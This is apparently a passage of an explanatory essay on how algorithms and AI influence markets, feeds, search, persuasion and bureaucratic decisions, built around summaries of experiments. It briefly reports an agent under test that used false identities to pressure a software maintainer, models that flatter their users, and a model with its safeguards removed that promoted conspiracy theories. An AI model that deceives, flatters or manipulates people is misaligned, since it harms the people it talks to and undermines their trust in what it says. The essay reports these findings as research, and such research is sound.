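Programs have gone further in financial markets, where they decide when to buy and sell as well as at what price. Estimates of how much trading they do depend on the definition, and the best-known official ones are old. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote that estimates typically put high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within fractions of a second, at half of share trading or more. A 2014 study by the European regulator ESMA put the figure at 24 per cent counting only specialist firms, and 43 per cent counting anyone whose orders were fast enough. Neither figure includes slower programs, such as those that sell a large holding in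 small pieces over a day.

One of those slower programs was central to the official account of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, which the SEC and the futures market regulator published that September. At 2.32 pm on the day of the crash, an investment firm started using the program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set it to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

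High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. This reselling increased the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, although there were hardly any new buyers.

The fall spread to shares, and many firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved too far. For some companies' shares, the only offers left were placeholder prices that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 that day, briefly sold for a cent. At one point the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below its previous close.

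At 28 seconds past 2.45, a safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and most share prices had recovered by about three o'clock. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from prices just before the crash. Officials chose this threshold after the event. An investor who had sold at half price fell short of it and had to accept the loss.

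Harari forecasts that finance will pass beyond human understanding, as it did for some minutes that afternoon. The official explanation took almost five months, and the Chicago exchange disputed its claim that the selling program was to blame. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. But people did not need to understand the crash to stop it, because they had written the rule for the pause in advance. They also had the authority to undo the trades.

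### Who sets a price that nobody chose?

A market crash gets attention because it is sudden and hurts investors. People are less likely to notice when a kettle costs a fifth too much, and no exchange will cancel that sale as it might cancel trades made during a crash.

The shop's owner has formal authority over the price, but her program has much of the real authority. She is like the boss who approves her adviser's recommendations, except that the boss in that model loses something when she approves the wrong project. The shopkeeper gains from a price that is too high, so she has little reason to examine how the program reached it and may not know that it is above the competitive level.

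This is still power over customers, since it reliably makes them pay more than they would in a competitive market. It belongs to the sellers, who get the money and could each switch their program off at any time. The programs gain nothing. But no seller had to decide to use this power, or even know she had it, and antitrust law mostly depends on finding an agreement between people. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." If each firm bought its own program and none of them agreed to anything, it is less clear what law they would have broken.

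## How much do feeds and search rankings change what people think?

Pricing software can make people pay more without changing what they believe. If feeds and search rankings do change beliefs, that matters more than the effect of pricing software for the claim that machines could control human affairs. To test whether they do, researchers randomly assign users to different rankings. The groups are similar at the start, so any later difference in opinion comes from the ranking or from chance.

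### Facebook without the ranking

The best-known experiments of this kind took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta let outside academics test Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of volunteers from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, with more than 20,000 people on each platform.

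Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one made a large difference to what people saw, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). On Facebook, political posts increased by 15 per cent. Posts from untrustworthy sources increased by 69 per cent, though they had made up only 2.6 per cent of the feed. Uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked one.

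But after three months, the two groups did not measurably differ in their policy views, political knowledge or affective polarisation (disliking the other party and its supporters while liking one's own).

Two more experiments in the project had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which cut the political news they saw by more than half. They knew less about the news afterwards, but their opinions stayed the same. The other showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, which supply about half of what a typical Facebook user sees. This had no measurable effect on how they rated the candidates or whether they believed false claims.

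Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that running the experiment for two years instead of three months might have given a different answer, and that people were also hearing about the election from television and radio. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project, reports that Meta paid the research costs. Meta had agreed not to censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

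### The emergency measures

However, Meta could still change the feed while the academics were studying it. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, even though the changes altered one side of the comparison.

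Guess and colleagues found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. If the emergency measures caused all of that fall and applied throughout the experiment, an ordinary ranked feed would have had only about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, roughly half the reported gap. This calculation is crude because the fall began more than a month into the experiment and the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. A surge of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

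The letter weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from bad sources. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the emergency measures probably made the two feeds differ more in untrustworthy content, and people's opinions were still much the same. But for much of the experiment the academics were testing an unusually cautious version of the feed, so their results don't show what the normal one would have done.

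Partnerships like this one are rare and highly selective, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can work without the company's help by altering the feed in the user's own browser or by using a setting the platform already offers.

### Switching the ranking on

In 2023, X had a setting that let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this setting. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

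Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

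For every 100 people who switched the ranking on, five or six more held this opinion than would have otherwise. Given the margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from about one to ten. Seven weeks of the ranked feed did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

Switching the ranking off did not reverse these effects. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching it off moved people 0.02 in the same direction, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The switching-off part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the switching-on part, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

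Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The ranked feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that if these people went back to the chronological feed, it would contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

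Suppose a man follows only his friends and his football club. He turns on the ranked feed, laughs at an activist's post and follows her. If he turns the ranking off a month later, he will still see everything she posts.

This could reconcile the X experiment with the Meta one. Meta's users had used ranked feeds for years, and when the researchers removed the ranking, users kept the friends, pages and groups they had collected in that time. The experiment could therefore show that three more months of ranking made little difference, but not what the earlier years had done. People who leave a platform lose both the ranking and the accounts they follow, and in a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation.

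But other explanations are possible. The people who began on X's chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to be in control. The platforms also differ. X's ranking favoured conservative content, and a ranking that favoured both sides equally might change individual opinions without moving the average. An experiment that switched the ranking on for new Facebook users would help show which explanation is right.

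The conservative tilt may not have been deliberate. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform.

### Moving hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have cancelled each other out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only one kind of post within the feed.

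Researchers recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while the remaining participants kept their normal feeds.

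Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than people with normal feeds, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The researchers say each shift is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the margins of error are wide, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 points or as large as 4.

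The two effects are about the same size, even though the first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts and the second saw only 23 per cent more. If every hostile post did the same harm, the first effect should have been about four times as large. Chance may explain the similarity, but the result is still a reason not to estimate a feed's influence by counting posts.

About three-quarters of the participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. They also spent about as much time there as before, and liked and shared posts at about the same rate. A platform could probably make a change like this without most users noticing, and without losing much business.

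### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test during and after the 2024 election. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension showed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives, assigned at random. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers.

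| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but within the range of chance |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | Lower, but within the range of chance |
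| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, but within the range of chance |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person with a normal feed about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 if the altered feeds had no effect. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own.

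The altered feeds had no detectable effect on well-being or support for political violence. Even the ranking that added news didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a company can make its feed less divisive without losing much of its users' time.

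Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that the altered feeds had driven people away. The extension worked only on computers, but most people read social media on their phones, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them everywhere.

### What short experiments can miss

An experiment that lasts a week or a few months can underestimate or overestimate a feed's effect. Suppose a hostile feed makes someone 2 degrees colder towards the other party each week, and half of any coldness wears off by the following week. A one-week experiment will find an effect of 2 degrees. If she keeps the same feed for a year, the total will approach 4 degrees (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on), twice what the experiment found. If her feed returns to normal after the first week, only about an eighth of a degree will be left four weeks later,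 so the experiment's result will greatly overstate the lasting effect.

The effects in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues may have faded. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but there was no significant effect on emotions in a survey after the experiment. The effect on feelings towards the other party was also larger during scrolling (3.2 degrees) than afterwards.

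The effects in the longer experiment were no larger, which suggests that such effects level off. But the two experiments changed different things, and slower changes, such as people following new accounts, might take years to affect their opinions.

Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also can't show what happens when a platform changes everyone's. Politicians and journalists learn which posts rank highly and write more of them, so even people with chronological feeds read posts written to rank well. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta experiment, which compared two groups of users on the same platform at the same time and so could not detect an effect that reached both.

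### Search results

People often use a search engine because they haven't yet made up their minds, so its ranking might influence them more than a feed does. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015. They gave Americans who knew little about Australian politics a mock search engine and asked them to research the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top and others saw pages favouring her opponent. Afterwards, people's preferences had moved towards the candidate the ranking favoured, and many had not noticed any bias.

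Epstein and Robertson also tested more than 2,000 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. They concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. The figure is the growth in support for the candidate the rankings favour. If 50 out of 100 undecided people leaned towards her before searching, a 20 per cent shift would bring her to 60.

That would decide many elections, but it probably overstates what a real search engine could do. The participants had one source of information and gave their opinions straight after using it. Real voters also hear from friends, television and the other candidate, and they may forget what they read in the weeks before they vote.

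In 2017, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment and found a shift of 39 per cent, close to the 37 per cent in one of their earlier tests. Warning people that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22 per cent, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14 per cent.

A separate group, Draws and colleagues, got a different result in 2021. They showed people balanced search results on debated topics and varied only the order. The order made no difference to how much attitudes changed, but people tended to adopt the view that most of the pages they had read supported. The two sets of findings are compatible if a ranking influences people mainly by determining which pages they open. When people have thirty pages and limited time, the order largely determines which ones they read, but with a short list they may read both sides whatever the order.

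These experiments show what a biased search engine could do, but they don't show that any real one is biased. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which users see only results that fit their existing views.

### Summaries in place of links

Google now puts an AI-written summary above many search results. The Pew Research Center examined the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. When a page of results had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it had none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a few sentences can answer.

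Fewer clicks do harm mainly when the summaries are wrong. In experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues in 2023, people compared products using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those using the language model worked faster, and their choices were about as accurate as the other group's when its information was correct. When it made a mistake, they tended to rely on it anyway.

Language models may also affect which questions people ask. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who researched a debated topic with a conversational model asked more one-sided questions than people who used an ordinary search engine. The bias was stronger when the model's answers supported their opinion.

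A searcher who distrusts the first result can scroll down to the second. But if a summary leaves out a source that disagrees, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. The reader would have to look at the other results to find out, and the Pew records suggest that most people who see a summary don't.

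## How much can an AI system change minds by talking to people?

A person who disagrees with a post in her feed can scroll past it, but if she objects to something a language model tells her, she gets an answer within seconds, and she can keep objecting and getting answers for as long as she likes.

In the largest test of persuasion by conversational AI, nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue for, and on average a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards that side, compared with a control group. Chatting with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41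 per cent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

### What makes a model persuasive

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in initial training added about 1.6 points. The training that developers do afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points.

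The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as the older GPT-4o's. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build a very persuasive system. This may be harder than they suggest, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations.

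Information about the listener helped surprisingly little. Telling the AI what people thought at the start and why, or training it on details such as their age and party, added less than half a point on average. In the economic models of persuasion, a sender gains from knowing what the listener believes. But participants in these experiments explained their views as they chatted, so even an AI given no information beforehand could soon infer what they believed.

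The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple one.

Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by about 16 points, or 26 if they had disagreed at the start, and about 30 per cent of the claims made in those conversations were inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It is more likely that a model runs out of accurate claims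 when it has to produce 25 in nine minutes.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

None of this shows whether an AI system is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and debaters who had competed at world championships. They could prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000.

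The AI systems moved people by about 14 points, 6 more than the debaters did, and no individual human did better than the AI. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but the debaters still moved people about 4 points less than the AI did.

The coached debaters did as well as the AI when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI normally sent messages of nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come from making more arguments rather than better ones. The experiment's rules increased this advantage, because nobody could paste in prepared text or start typing before the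 other person had replied. The study didn't test speech, where a listener can take in only so many words a minute from any speaker.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. They resembled the judge who wrongly trusts the prosecutor's reports, and the theoretical limit on persuasion does not hold for such a judge.

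In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers don't usually work this way, and it's easier to give away part of a pound one has just received than to sign up for a monthly payment. Even so, the experiment shows that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

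### Petitions and votes

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatting with an AI about a petition made people more likely to sign it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and participants who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The chat made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first of two experiments and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

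The models and instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign could therefore gain a lot from a chatbot that gets supporters to act, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

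Voting is harder to study because ballots are secret, so researchers rely on what people say. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people chatted with an AI that supported one of the two main candidates. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that in the contest between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump the AI moved people by "a couple of percentage points", more than campaign adverts usually do. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put some of them on their guard.

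Other comparisons with adverts suggest that models are improving. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two versions of Claude were about as persuasive as campaign videos. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found that they were more persuasive than campaign adverts.

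### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theories they discussed fell by about 20 per cent on average, and they became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

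If people are hard to fool, a model should be more persuasive when it argues against conspiracy theories than when it argues for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively.

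The truth still had some advantages. Sixteen per cent of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories, but such safeguards help only when whoever runs the model wants them.

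After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Because the researchers corrected everyone straight away, the study can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### Suggestions while writing

An AI system can also change opinions without arguing. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

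Researchers led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman got similar results in 2026 with about 2,500 people and topics such as the death penalty. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even for people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, although warnings had partly worked in the experiments on search rankings. The suggestions also shifted opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did.

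*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with such an assistant, offers an explanation. It found that people stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones the assistant suggested. Someone who rejects a suggestion that the death penalty deters murder has still spent that time thinking about deterrence rather than, say, wrongful convictions.

### How long the effects last

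The writing experiments measured opinions only just after the task. Several of the conversation studies contacted people again later.

| Study | Subject | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British political issues | About 10 points | 36 to 42 per cent of it after a month |
| Chen and colleagues | US immigration policy | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
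| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | About 2 points in the US, more elsewhere | About a third of it after more than a month |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories | Belief down by about 20 per cent | Still present after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donations from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence | None detectable after four and a half months |

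Most, but not all, of the political effect wears off within weeks. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes to British policies fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. By contrast, the effect on conspiracy beliefs did not shrink at all in two months, according to the researchers quoted by Nieman Lab. This may be because people keep hearing both sides of the immigration debate but seldom hear new arguments that the moon landing was faked.

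It matters less that persuasion fades if the persuader needs only one action. The donors had already given their money when the effect wore off, and a campaign that persuades a voter on the morning of an election doesn't need her to agree a month later.

### From a paid survey to a population

Most participants in these experiments were paid. A campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. To test how difficult that is, Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to chat with an AI. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes, even if every conversation worked as well as in the survey. That could decide a very close election, but not most elections.

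The study estimated that winning a vote would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. However, it assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect outside the survey and that adverts would keep only 1 per cent of theirs, the lowest guess from the twelve experts it consulted. With the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, adverts would be cheaper than chatbots, at about $7 a vote.

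Rival messages reduce the effect further. In the American election experiment, chatbots moved people towards whichever candidate they argued for, Trump or Harris. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots and reach equally many people, each will gain about as many voters as it loses. But this only happens when an opponent has the money and the motive to reply. A presidential candidate faces such an opponent, but a company that wants to build a quarry in a small town may not.

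### The assistant people already use

These obstacles are much smaller for a company whose chatbot people already use. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Users start the conversations themselves, usually because they want help, and there is no opposing campaign on most of the questions they ask. If an assistant with that many users changed how 1% of them answered some question, it would affect 12 million people. Most of the experiments described here would be too small to detect such an effect.

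The company would not have to intend this, since training on users' approval can give a model habits that nobody chose. But the experiments can't show how large the effect would be, because nearly all of them used models that researchers had told to persuade. Most people also ask assistants about things like recipes and spreadsheets more often than about immigration.

Repeated conversations could make up for the fading of each one's effect. If someone had one persuasive conversation a month and 40 per cent of each shift in their views lasted until the next, the total shift would level off at about one and two-thirds times the first. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. They might work less well because the person has heard the arguments before, or better because the person has come to trust the assistant. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive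 as users' trust grows, but Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

People's trust in AI may not depend much on whether it is honest. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, people trusted AI more after a single conversation, and their trust rose slightly more when the model had argued for the conspiracy theory than when it had argued against it. When the model argued for the theory, it was usually agreeing with something the person already half believed, and people rated it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

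An AI agent can start conversations itself. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused. Average changes in opinion are a poor guide to this sort of influence, because persuading one person can be enough. Someone who maintains widely used software can approve a change that reaches thousands of computers.

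## When do people sign decisions that a machine has in effect made?

A system that prepares a person's decisions may not have to persuade them of anything. For example, an official in a city's housing office might have to decide 80 applications for emergency grants in a seven-hour day, or one about every five minutes. Software picks out the pages it rates as relevant, drafts a letter granting or refusing the money, and puts the letter on her screen above a button marked "confirm". Reading a whole file takes her 25 minutes, so she could check only 16 of the 80 even if she did nothing else all day.

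An official who signs decisions drafted by software has the right to reject any draft. But if the software leaves out a doctor's letter, she won't know there was one. She can approve a draft with one click, but has to write a new one if she disagrees. She may also have to explain any disagreement to her supervisor, but nobody asks her to justify an approval. If a decision turns out badly, she is safer having agreed with the software.

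In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss decides how much checking is worthwhile, whereas this official's managers made that decision for her by giving her 80 files.

### Rule by algorithm

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, calls this kind of government an algocracy. In it, algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how the people involved can deal with the facts and with one another. He took the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who held that prices guide people in a market, rules in a bureaucracy and algorithms in an algocracy. Danaher explicitly does not mean machines seizing power for their own ends.

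Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones. Tax software with a human "in the loop" picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it searches the records constantly and recommends whom to pursue, and officials can overrule it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can overrule it. The housing official is formally in the loop, but Danaher points out that this is little help if the software's reasons are too complicated for anyone to follow.

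Danaher's argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by the wise. If good results make a way of governing legitimate, and some group reliably gets better results, that group seems to have a claim to rule. Danaher replaces the group with algorithms. If software catches more tax cheats than officials do and accuses fewer innocent people, going back to the officials is hard to defend. But Danaher thinks legitimacy also requires that people can understand and take part in decisions that bind them. He doubts that a state can keep the better results and restore enough human understanding, at least without giving up other things people value.

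This is an argument about what would make government legitimate, and it applies only where the software decides better. Older bureaucracies were not very open either, and someone a clerk turned down in 1975 might never have learned why. But a court could have called the clerk as a witness, and the judge would have understood the answer.

### The emperor's red ink

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) looks for the same problem in imperial China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power himself. But reports kept coming from the provinces, more than one man could deal with. Secretaries came to read them first and attach a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own, but writing his own meant working through the whole matter again, so the draft usually became the decision.

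Niu takes two other lessons from earlier dynasties. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. News of a famine couldn't affect his decision to approve a campaign if it reached him afterward. At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer. After that, few people would tell the emperor anything the chancellor disliked.

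Niu sees modern counterparts in software that selects documents, language models that write drafts, and models that learn from people's approval to tell them what they want to hear. The last comparison, with Zhao Gao, is the loosest because he was planning a revolt, while a chatbot can flatter people without planning anything. The comparison between the secretaries and models that write drafts is closer because it depends on the effort of rejecting a draft, not on anyone's motives.

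Niu also compares the quality of government online services in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 with whether a public database recorded any AI failure in each country. When online services improved by a tenth of the scale, the chance of a recorded failure the next year was about 10 percentage points lower. Among countries and years with at least one recorded failure, better services were not associated with fewer failures. Niu suggests that efficient digital administrations deal with many problems internally, before outsiders notice.

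This evidence is weak. The main result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and a second test that meets the standard relies on only six countries. Niu accepts that well-run states may simply be safer and that the figures can't settle the matter. The database also covers all kinds of AI, including companies' products, so a self-driving car crash could count as much as a wrongly refused grant. The figures don't show any official approving a draft, and Niu relies on history, analogy and earlier research on automation for that part of the theory.

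### Following bad advice

Experiments can at least test whether people reject bad advice when they are free to. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

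In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. One further experiment added a time limit, and another added immediate feedback and payment for correct answers.

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, in a laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
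| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

These figures make the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Its wrong answer was the one many people think of first, and participants in the first experiment who had no chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. Accuracy is a better guide to the harm. People without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of puzzles correctly, compared with 71 per cent for people with it when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore cut correct answers by nearly a third, although people consulted it on only about half the puzzles. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

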